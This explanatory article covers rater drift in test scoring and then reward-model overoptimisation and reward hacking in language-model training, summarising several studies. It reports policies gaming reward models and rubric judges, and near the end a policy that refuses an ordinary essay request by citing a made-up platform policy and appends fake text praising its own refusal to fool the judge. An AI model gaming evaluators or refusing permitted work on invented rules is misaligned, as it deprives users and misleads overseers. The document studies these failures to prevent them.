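The first safeguard is a clear rubric, because vague wording lets raters invent their own rules. NCIEA describes a rubric that gave 3 points for a "thorough and accurate explanation" with at least two details from the passage. The revised criteria were the required concept and two supporting details. Such changes improved agreement between raters by up to 30%, but they are worth making only if the rubric still measures what the question was meant to test.

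Training comes next, and raters have to reach a set level of accuracy before they score real papers. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils. Its new scorers must also show that their scoring is consistent with previous years', according to NCES, the federal statistics agency that runs it. This keeps a new team from setting its own standard, as half of Wildman's pairs did.

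Once scoring starts, a second person independently scores some of the answers. NAEP double-scores 5% of answers in its large state samples and 25% in its smaller national ones. Palermo's *The Quest for Consistency* reports that state tests usually double-score 10% to 20%. The acceptable level of agreement depends on the question. NCES expects nearly 100% on a simple two-point mathematics item but accepts 60% on a complex writing task marked out of six. Double scoring finds careless or eccentric individuals, but it would not have found anything wrong with the two raters in the invented case.

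Supervisors therefore also reread papers that individual scorers have marked, and bring the team together to recalibrate. In a recalibration meeting, everyone scores the same few papers, compares the results with settled scores and discusses the differences. Without the settled scores, a meeting can spread one confident person's private rule to the whole team. NAEP makes its trainers responsible for preventing drift, using such calibration sets and wall charts that remind scorers of the rules.

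Scorers know when they are in a meeting, however, and the observer experiments suggest that they will take more care there than usual. Programmes can avoid this by seeding, which means mixing papers that experts have already scored in with the ordinary ones. Scorers who can't tell which papers are seeded can't take extra care with them. Because the check compares their scores with the experts', it can also show that a whole team has drifted together. According to NCIEA, managers may respond to the results by retraining a scorer, having the work rescored, or dismissing the scorer. Seeding works less well if scorers come to recognise the papers or if the experts have drifted too.

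None of this guarantees that this year's scores mean the same as those from several years ago. To check that, programmes use trend scoring, in which current scorers re-mark answers from an earlier test. NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* records, for instance, that in 2020 NAEP had scorers re-mark nine-year-olds' reading answers from 2012. The pupils' work is identical, so a real difference in average scores must come from the scoring. For items worth two or three points, agreement between the old and new scores should be within 8 percentage points of the agreement between scorers in the earlier year. For items worth four to six points, it should be within 10.

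Trend scoring shows that two groups of scorers differ, but it doesn't show which group was right. Programmes can use the difference to adjust the new scores, and NCIEA notes that the aim is only to make the two years comparable. The adjustment may bring careful new scoring into line with poorer old scoring.

### Which old papers to rescore

The choice of old papers can make raters appear to drift when they have not. In the ETS report *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) showed that this choice can make both the percentage of exact agreement and the usual test for a difference in averages (a t-test) misleading.

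Every score contains some luck. Suppose that 1,000 pupils answer a question scored 1 or 2, that 900 answers deserve a 1 and 100 deserve a 2, and that scorers get one answer in ten wrong. They give a 2 to 90 of the answers that deserve it and to 90 that deserve a 1, so half of the 180 answers with a 2 don't deserve it. Years later, equally accurate scorers mark the answers again and make their own mistakes. They give a 2 to only half of the answers that got a 2 the first time, and to about 11% of those that got a 1.

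Suppose the programme rescores 100 papers from each group. The old average is 1.5 by design. The new scorers give about 61 papers a 2, so their average is about 1.3 and they look much stricter, although nothing about the scoring has changed. If the sample had kept the original proportions, 82% with a 1 and 18% with a 2, the two averages would have matched.

*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) gives a starker example, in which the chance of each new score, given the old one, stays the same and only the mix of papers from different score levels changes. Depending on that mix, the usual test indicates no drift, greater leniency or greater strictness. In the paper's simulations, samples with equal numbers from each score level produced far too many false alarms, while samples in the original proportions did not. Programmes still have a good reason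 to include extra papers from the rare levels, since a proportional sample may contain too few of them to show where scorers are going wrong.

The solution is to compare the new scores with second scores from the original year. In the example, a second scorer in the original year would have given a 2 to half of the papers that first received a 2. The new scorers also give a 2 to half of them, so there is no sign of drift. The analyst repeats this at each score level and combines the results. In Donoghue and Sgammato's simulations, this method gave false alarms only about 2% of the time, whatever the mix of papers, and detected most of the real changes, although small changes were hard to find with only 50 papers. The method requires papers that were scored twice in the original year.

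## What goes wrong when a trained reward model is optimised too hard?

A trained reward model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay fixed until developers retrain it, so it keeps giving the same answer the same score and doesn't drift as human raters do. Its scores still become less reliable, because as the policy learns what scores well, it writes answers less and less like those the reward model learned from.

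### Why unfamiliar answers get the wrong score

A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and the gap between two answers' scores gives the estimated probability that people would choose the higher-scoring one. A gap of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%, and a gap of 0 to 50%.

The pairs record which answer won but not why. If longer answers usually won because they contained more information, a reward model that rewards length fits the data about as well as one that rewards information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that many different reward functions can explain the same preferences, however many comparisons developers collect. The difference matters once the policy writes longer answers than those in the training pairs. Beyond some length, extra text adds nothing useful, but a reward model that learned to reward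 length keeps raising the score.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, found that leading reward models gave high scores to answers with no punctuation and to answers with random text in the middle. Such answers are probably rare in the training pairs, so the models had little chance to learn to score them low.

### The rise and fall of quality

Researchers had often seen answers get worse when they optimised a policy too hard against a reward model, but measuring the effect required many human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to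 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised a policy against them. The small model's score was the proxy, and the gold model's score was the reference.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, so the policy itself doesn't change. Reinforcement learning does change the policy. To measure how far either method had moved from the original policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

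$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the original policy writes answer *y*, $\pi(y)$ is the probability after optimisation, and the average is over the answers that come out after optimisation. The divergence is 0 if nothing has changed, and it grows as answers that used to be rare become common. For best-of-*n* it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, using natural logarithms. Gao and colleagues took its square root as their distance, *d*, and found that these curves fitted the change in the reference score, *R*:

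$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Roughly, α is how fast quality rises at first, and β is how strongly the reward model's errors lower it again. Each method has its own values. In an invented example, best-of-*n* has α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Distance *d* | Answers to choose from (*n*) | Change in quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
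| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | about 6 | +0.8 |
| 2.5 | about 1,400 | +1.25 |
| 4 | about 24 million | +0.8 |
| 5 | about 200 billion | 0 |

Quality peaks at a distance of 2.5 and is back at its starting level at 5. The proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would see no reason to stop. In this example, best-of-*n* would become impractical long before it did much harm, since hardly anyone will generate 24 million answers to one prompt. Reinforcement learning can go much further, because each step starts from the policy the last step produced. But its distances aren't directly comparable with those of best-of-*n*, because reinforcement learning takes a larger divergence to produce the same improvement or damage.

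Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for *n* up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in true quality to answers unlike the training data, where the link between score and quality weakens or breaks. They do so because random error in the scores can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Choosing high scores then selects for luck as well as quality, so only half of each point gained is real, but quality still rises with the proxy score.

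Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they tolerated more optimisation. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, below which reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons gave much better results than training four times on the same ones, which made no difference. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

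Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but didn't improve its answers at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on the training settings.

The experiment leaves out the errors people make when they prefer an answer that only looks right, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. Gao and colleagues also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and cautioned that the curves might not hold for more capable policies.

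### How much optimisation can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the largest achievable gain in quality is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

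Further optimisation can help while *K* is below log *M*. Once *K* passes log *M*, the comparisons contain too little information to support further improvement, and the policy is likely to start exploiting the reward model's errors. The safe amount of optimisation therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By this rule, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise the maximum gain by about 41%.

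They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the rule explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality. A rule based on log *M* without the square root explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. A rule with gains proportional to *M* itself explained only 57.1%. The trend held when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. They used only best-of-*n* and a mathematical approximation to reinforcement learning, so the rule still has to be tested on policies that change during training.

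### Why errors among the best answers matter most

A reward model makes mistakes about good and bad answers alike. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that mistakes about the best ones do most of the damage. They start from a known result about training with a KL penalty. If λ is the weight of the penalty and *r*(*y*) is the proxy score, the ideal policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

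With λ = 0.1, the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability is 148 times as large for an answer that scores 1 as for one that scores 0.5. The policy soon writes mostly answers near the top of the proxy scale, so the proxy's errors on lower-scoring answers hardly affect it.

Their formula for the resulting quality can be used to compare two faulty scorers. Let quality be an answer's rank among the original policy's answers, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), so that the average before training is 0.5. One scorer reverses the order of the worst half of the answers, and the other reverses the order of the best half.

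| Scorer | Light optimisation (λ = 1) | Stronger (λ = 0.1) | Very strong (λ = 0.01) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No errors | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Worst half reversed | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Best half reversed | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Reversing the worst half of the answers does almost no harm, while reversing the best half reproduces the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. The two faulty scorers look about equally good under light optimisation, so a short training run would not show which one is dangerous. The theory assumes that answers of equal quality always get equal scores, but real reward models also respond to features such as length, and those errors may not follow this pattern.

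### Rubrics that separate excellent from good

To score the best answers accurately, a reward model needs examples of excellent answers, which the policy rarely produces. Stronger models can supply them, but a reward model trained on their answers may learn their style instead of what makes the answers good. Zhang and colleagues tried this with medical questions. The policy scored 0.304 on HealthBench, a benchmark with physician-written criteria, when the reward model was trained on the policy's own answers, and 0.280 when it was trained on answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

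They then used the strong answers to improve rubrics. GPT-4.1 first wrote a rubric from the prompt alone. A program used this rubric to score a pool of strong answers, then took the top two and prompted GPT-4.1 to identify how they differed. GPT-4.1 revised the rubric to reflect the difference, and the process repeated with the new top two.

In one example, the patient had a blood clot in a large vein behind the eyes. Both answers identified the clot, called it an emergency and recommended antibiotics, and each scored 18 out of 20 on the first rubric. The revised rubric added items for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis and for naming other nerves that might be affected. Only one answer met both, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

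The team trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with each scorer. The win rates below are against a stronger version of the same model, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Scorer used in training | Win rate | HealthBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model, policy's own answers | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Reward model, own and Gemini answers | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubric from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric revised with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 |
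| Rubric revised with one pair of stronger answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubric revised with four pairs of strong, varied answers | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The unrevised rubric did slightly worse than the reward model, so the revised rubric's advantage came from the revisions. The win rates may be inflated because GPT-4.1 decided them and also wrote the rubrics, so the HealthBench gain is better evidence.

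In longer training runs, quality peaked early and then fell quickly with the first rubrics or those revised only once. Repeated revision using varied answers made over-optimisation set in much later but did not prevent it. Accuracy on pairs of strong answers also remained modest. The best-performing rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference on 47.9% of these pairs, up from 40.3% for the first rubrics, counting ties as wrong.

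### Are checklists better than reward models?

Checklists did better in a broader comparison, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built a checklist for each of 130,000 user instructions. To make each one, a 72-billion-parameter model looked at answers of varying quality, listed the ways they could fail and turned these into weighted yes-or-no questions. The same model then graded pairs of answers on each question, helped by short programs where code could check the item exactly.

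They used the scores to label one answer in each pair as better, and trained a 7-billion-parameter policy directly on the labelled pairs. For comparison, they also labelled pairs in the same way using two leading reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. The first three benchmarks in the table test whether answers follow detailed instructions, and the last two test general helpfulness.

| Benchmark | Before training | Checklists | Skywork | ArmoRM |
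| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval (strict, whole prompt) | 72.5 | 72.6 | 68.0 | 70.2 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 50.8 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.2 | 44.8 | 37.6 |

Only the checklists improved results on all five benchmarks. But the Skywork reward model did slightly better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval, so the paper's title overstates the result. Checklists did best where users set explicit requirements, which are easy to turn into checklist items. A reward model may be better at capturing the overall impression that makes people prefer one answer to another.

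The reward models also picked the preferred answer more often than checklists did on RewardBench, a standard test. On its safety questions they were right 93.0% and 90.5% of the time, compared with 71.4% for checklists. But training with the reward models often gave worse results, so accuracy on a fixed set of answer pairs is a poor guide to how useful a scorer will be for training.

The study by Viswanathan and colleagues offers less evidence about over-optimisation, because the policy trained on a fixed set of pairs and didn't keep producing new answers to be scored. The problem is still possible, since Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied it in methods that train on preferences directly. Viswanathan and colleagues saw gaming in early trials, when some policies wrote an overview of the answer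 instead of the answer itself. They added a requirement to every checklist that the response be direct and contain no off-topic material. Another drawback is that grading took about four days on eight high-end processors.

### Combining several reward models

Developers who keep a reward model can try to make it harder to game. One common method is an ensemble, which is a group of reward models whose scores the developers average. An answer that fools one member may not fool the rest. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how much this depends on whether the members make the same mistakes. If there are *J* members, each with error variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

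$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

Averaging five reward models with unrelated errors reduces the variance of the error to a fifth of a single model's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to three fifths, and adding more models can't bring it below half. Reward models trained on similar data are likely to share errors. If they all overrate long answers, for example, their average does too.

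Some methods also lower an answer's score when the members disagree about it. But the members can agree because they share an error, as happens when human raters drift together, and Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect such an error from the scores alone. Disagreement also reveals little about the quality of ordinary answers. Bukharin and colleagues found almost no correlation between disagreement and quality for these answers (−0.05), although the correlation was strong (−0.70) for answers designed to fool a reward model.

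Running five reward models also takes about five times as much compute as running one. Averaging the weights of several models to make a single one reduces this. *UMM-RM* (2025) reports less gaming with a related technique, which trains several specialised components and then merges them. But the benefits of merging vary. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied training in rounds, with new preference data and a new reward model each time. Averaging the reward models' scores did not significantly improve on using only the latest one, and averaging their weights made a difference only when the policy had moved an intermediate distance from its original version. The most robust approach was to pool the preference data from all the rounds and restart the policy from its original version. However, the reward models were tiny, and the larger of them gained more from being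 combined.

### Correcting for length

Reward models often favour long answers. To correct for this, developers may balance the lengths of answers in the training pairs, subtract points for length, or train the reward model to score length separately and then discard that score. These corrections can make answers shorter without making them better.

Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with and without a length penalty. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Their explanation is that training still favours whatever raises the score, so when extra length no longer raises it, the policy shifts towards other features that the reward model scores highly,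 in this case a confident tone.

It can exploit many other features too. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text among those that can affect a score. A correction may even strengthen the bias it targets. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), one reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.369 with length on a new set of answers, and correcting for length raised it to 0.441. The effect on three other reward models was small.

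Developers usually check a correction to a reward model by scoring a fixed set of answers before and after it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this check can't distinguish a real improvement from a bias that has moved elsewhere, even if the true quality of every answer in the set is known. To distinguish them, developers have to optimise a policy against the corrected model and then measure several features of the policy's answers at once. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with enough evidence of this kind.

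### Limiting the reward and training on attacks

Another approach is to reduce what a policy can gain from extreme scores. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), Fu, Zhao and colleagues compared ways of transforming the score before using it in training. They recommend a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off below a fixed maximum, so that the policy gains less from pushing a high score higher. This reduces gaming but doesn't correct the reward model's errors. They tested it on a 2-billion-parameter policy with an older training method. It may work less well with GRPO, which divides by the spread of scores in each group and so enlarges small differences again.

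Adversarial training tries to correct the reward model's errors. Bukharin and colleagues trained a separate policy to attack a reward model by writing answers that the target model scored highly but a second reward model scored very low. The attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. The researchers then added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an attack as the rejected answer and an ordinary answer as the preferred one, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Policies could then train for three times as many steps before gaming appeared.

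*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found a benefit from hardening reward models against attacks. Policies trained with the hardened models stayed closer to the original policy, and an AI judge preferred their answers. This held even for a hardened model that did worse than the unhardened one on ordinary test data, which is further evidence that such tests don't measure resistance to gaming.

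Bukharin and colleagues' attack method relies on a second reward model to identify bad answers. If both models overrate the same kind of answer, the attacking policy isn't rewarded for producing it, and the error stays in the hardened model.

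## What does a model learn from a judge that misapplies the rubric?

A rubric lists what people value, so the judge doesn't have to infer it from pairs of answers. But the judge still has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion, and a policy can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of a policy's apparent progress comes from such mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. Every prompt had its own rubric. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same.

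A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics. The panel had no part in training, so its scores served as a reference. Any gap between the training judge's scores and the panel's had to come from how each applied the criteria.

The researchers chose the two judges by comparing several candidates' verdicts with the panel's majority verdict on answers from the untrained policy. The weak judge's mistakes were mostly wrong passes, especially in science. These are more dangerous in training than wrong fails, which the policy learns to avoid. Training rewards the policy for repeating whatever earned a wrong pass, so wrong passes tend to multiply.

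### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts in its subject. Mahmoud and colleagues picked out the newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge passed this time but had failed at the previous check. They then calculated

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

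If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects four, the exploitation rate is 40%. If two panel judges also reject a fifth criterion but the third accepts it, the rate is still 40%, so the measure tends to undercount exploitation. If the four rejected criteria were instead worth 5 points each and the other six 2 points each, the rate would rise to 20/32, or about 63%.

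| Training judge and subject | Agreement with panel before training | Wrong passes, as a share of all verdicts | Exploitation rate during training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

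According to the panel, by the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of what the policy was newly getting credit for was missing from its responses.

Even a policy that learned nothing would have an exploitation rate above zero. It writes a new answer at each check, so some criteria change from fail to pass by luck. Counting only those changes favors cases where the judge passed an answer by mistake. Luck therefore probably explains part of the 39% and the 63%. It may also explain part of the rise, because lucky passes make up more of the new credits once real progress stops.

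The total scores are better evidence because lucky passes and unlucky fails roughly cancel out. When the policy was trained with the weak judge, the panel's score for its medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The weak judge's own score kept rising to the end. The policy did improve at first, but its later gains appeared only in the weak judge's scores.

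The results were similar when the researchers tested both medical policies on 1,000 questions from HealthBench, an outside benchmark with physician-written criteria, using GPT-4.1 as the grader.

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

At its peak, the policy trained with the weak judge had made about three quarters of the best gain under the strong judge. After step 200, it lost about a fifth of what it had gained. A weak judge can therefore be useful for a while, but its scores did not show when to stop training. A check based on the policy's own probabilities came close to finding the right stopping point.

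Larger policies had the same problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run under the weak judge with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These did better by the panel's standard, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The team ran each combination only once, so small differences between runs could be luck, but a pattern that recurs in two subjects and three model sizes is unlikely to be.

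The figures for the strong judge are less certain than those for the weak one. When the researchers compared all the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject, the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel's members did. In medicine, for example, the strong judge's macro-F1 was 80.2, compared with 79.7 to 80.9 for the panel's members and 76.3 for the weak judge. Some of the 15% to 28% may therefore be cases where the panel was wrong to overrule the strong judge.

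### Three ways to misread a criterion

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs and sorted them by what the judge had failed to check. Almost all fell into three groups. The examples in the table are invented.

| The judge's error | Criterion | What the answer contains | Share of cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credits part of a compound criterion | Advises cooling a burn under running water and removing any jewellery near it | Advice to cool the burn, nothing about jewellery | 36.0% |
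| Reads in what the answer doesn't state | Explains that antibiotics don't help a cold because a virus causes it | "Antibiotics won't help your cold", with no reason | 34.6% |
| Matches the topic instead of the claim | States that water is densest at about 4 °C | "The density of water depends on its temperature" | 29.4% |

The most common mistake, accounting for about a third of all cases, was passing an answer that met only one of two required conditions. Judges that read too much into an answer sometimes supplied a missing reason or qualification, as in the cold example, and sometimes the whole claim. Matching by topic includes cases where the judge accepted a related concept, such as weight for mass, and cases where it checked only the general subject.

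The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer from this that the mistakes come from the task of checking text against a rubric rather than from the weaknesses of a particular model. If they are right, a better judge gives a policy fewer mistakes to exploit, but of the same kinds. The evidence for this is weaker than the large number of cases suggests, because models also classified the mistakes. GPT-5.4, a member of the panel, wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each case, and a smaller model assigned it to a group. Some of the uniformity may come from how these two models describe and group mistakes.

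The stable mix also suggests that the policy became better at near misses rather than finding one trick. These near misses include naming the right subject, meeting half of a requirement and leaving the judge to infer the rest. People who mark in a hurry make similar mistakes, which benefit students who have half-learned the material.

### Planting a bias to see when a policy finds it

A real judge has many faults at once, so it is hard to say which of them a policy is exploiting or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting a fault of their own. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One grades the answer against the rubric, and the other checks only whether the answer has a particular irrelevant feature. The policy trains on the combined score

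$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the rubric score, from 0 to 1, *b* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not, and α is the size of the bonus. In the main experiments α was 0.5, so an answer that deserved 0.6 would get 1.1 if it had the feature. "Unbiased" means only that the score leaves out the planted bias. The judge that produces it can still have faults, although its scores differed from two of the researchers' own by only 0.095 on average in a small check.

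Researchers planted four biases in the judge, one at a time. The judge favoured certain words, a warm closing tone, praise of the answer within the answer itself, or a rigid three-part format. They tried each bias on two sets of prompts: VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and HealthBench. All eight runs used Qwen3-4B as the policy.

In six of the eight, the policy learned to exploit the bias. The combined score kept climbing while the rubric score levelled off or fell. Wang and colleagues date the onset of gaming to the first step at which the average gap between the two scores and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature have both passed their thresholds. Since any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and used the most common result.

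| Prompts | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |

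They attribute the large differences in timing to the odds ratio, which measures whether a feature tended to accompany good answers during the first 60 steps, before any gaming. Take a phrase that appears in 20% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. Its odds are 1 to 4 among the good answers and 1 to 9 among the bad ones, so the odds ratio is 9/4, or 2.25. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both, and a ratio below 1 means it is more common in bad answers.

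When good answers often contain a feature, reinforcing good answers is enough to make the feature more common. The policy then produces it often enough to receive the bonus regularly. Self-praise had a ratio of about 0.5, so it tended to appear in answers that lost marks on the rubric, and the bonus had to outweigh that loss before self-praise could become more common.

### How much can six runs show?

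Within each set of prompts, the onsets come in the order that the odds ratios predict. Chance would produce that result one time in 36. But the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the onsets, and with so few runs, many other explanations would also fit. Self-praise, for instance, came last on both sets of prompts, possibly for reasons unrelated to its odds ratio.

The researchers also retrained with bonuses of 0.3 and 1 for two of the biases. They report that the relationship held, but their figures raise a further doubt. With a bonus of 0.3, the format bias on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the word bias on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79), so the policy should have found it sooner. Instead, the policy found the format bias at step 316 and the word bias at step 133. The order also reversed with a bonus of 1. These comparisons use two sets of prompts, which may differ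 in other ways, but at the least the odds ratio can't be the main influence on timing in general. A larger bonus did lead to earlier gaming in both cases.

Gaming didn't appear in two runs, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features are so rare in answers to such prompts that the policy seldom produced them, and the bonus would have needed longer training to take effect. This is plausible because GRPO can't reward a feature that no answer in the group contains. But rarity might explain the late onsets just as well, and an odds ratio doesn't measure how common a feature is.

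Once the policy found the word bias on HealthBench, the share of answers containing those words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. With the format bias on VerInstruct, the share of answers using the format took 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%. The researchers then asked the untrained model directly for each feature 300 times. It produced the words every time, the tone in 98.7% of attempts and self-praise in 95%, but the format in only 66%. The policy therefore probably exploited the format slowly because the format was hard to produce. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1 barely changed the speed, which supports this explanation. The explanation also suggests that difficulty protects a judge only from weak policies, since a more capable model would have less trouble with a three-part structure.

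The gaming hurt performance. Each column below gives results for policies trained on the matching prompts. Policies trained on VerInstruct were scored on IFBench, another test of following instructions.

| Training | IFBench | HealthBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Rubric score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| With bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| With bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
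| With bonus for format | 27.3 | – |
| With bonus for tone | – | 43.2 |

Every policy trained with a planted bias did worse than one trained on the rubric score alone, and four of the six did worse than before training. Self-praise lowered scores the most on both tests. Some of the six policies still held their scores on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which an AI judge compares pairs of answers. The self-praising policy from VerInstruct scored slightly higher there than before training. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge favors some of the same features.

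The experiments show clearly that a policy can find a judge's bias without any hint, and that this can damage the policy's other abilities. They are weak evidence of how quickly this would happen elsewhere, because all the runs used one small policy and the bias was a large, consistent bonus worth half the whole rubric. A real judge's biases are probably smaller and mixed together.

### Do judges that reason hold up better?

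Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which takes longer but usually makes them more accurate. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes a judge harder to game. They used GPT-OSS-120B, which Mahmoud and colleagues also used as the strong judge, to give each answer an overall score from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller judges to reproduce those scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to output only a number, while the reasoning judges also learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning. Finally, the researchers trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps.

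Non-reasoning judges produced results like those Gao and colleagues had found for reward models. Most policies eventually got the top score of 9 from the judge they trained with, while their reference scores rose and then fell sharply. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the original policy did not prevent it either.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference scores also kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A test on fixed answers would not have predicted the reasoning judges' advantage. A non-reasoning judge of 14 billion parameters agreed with the reference slightly better than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), yet policies trained with the non-reasoning judge collapsed.

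The late surge was another form of gaming. The researchers read answers from the policy based on Llama-3.1-8B and found that it had stopped helping users. Asked for a short essay on the habits that lead to success, for example, it refused and cited a made-up platform policy that forbade the request. It then added text that looked like the end of the answer, followed by an assessment that praised the refusal as correct. The reference judge believed the invented platform policy was real and gave the refusal a 9. All of the roughly 100 answers the researchers inspected followed much the same pattern.

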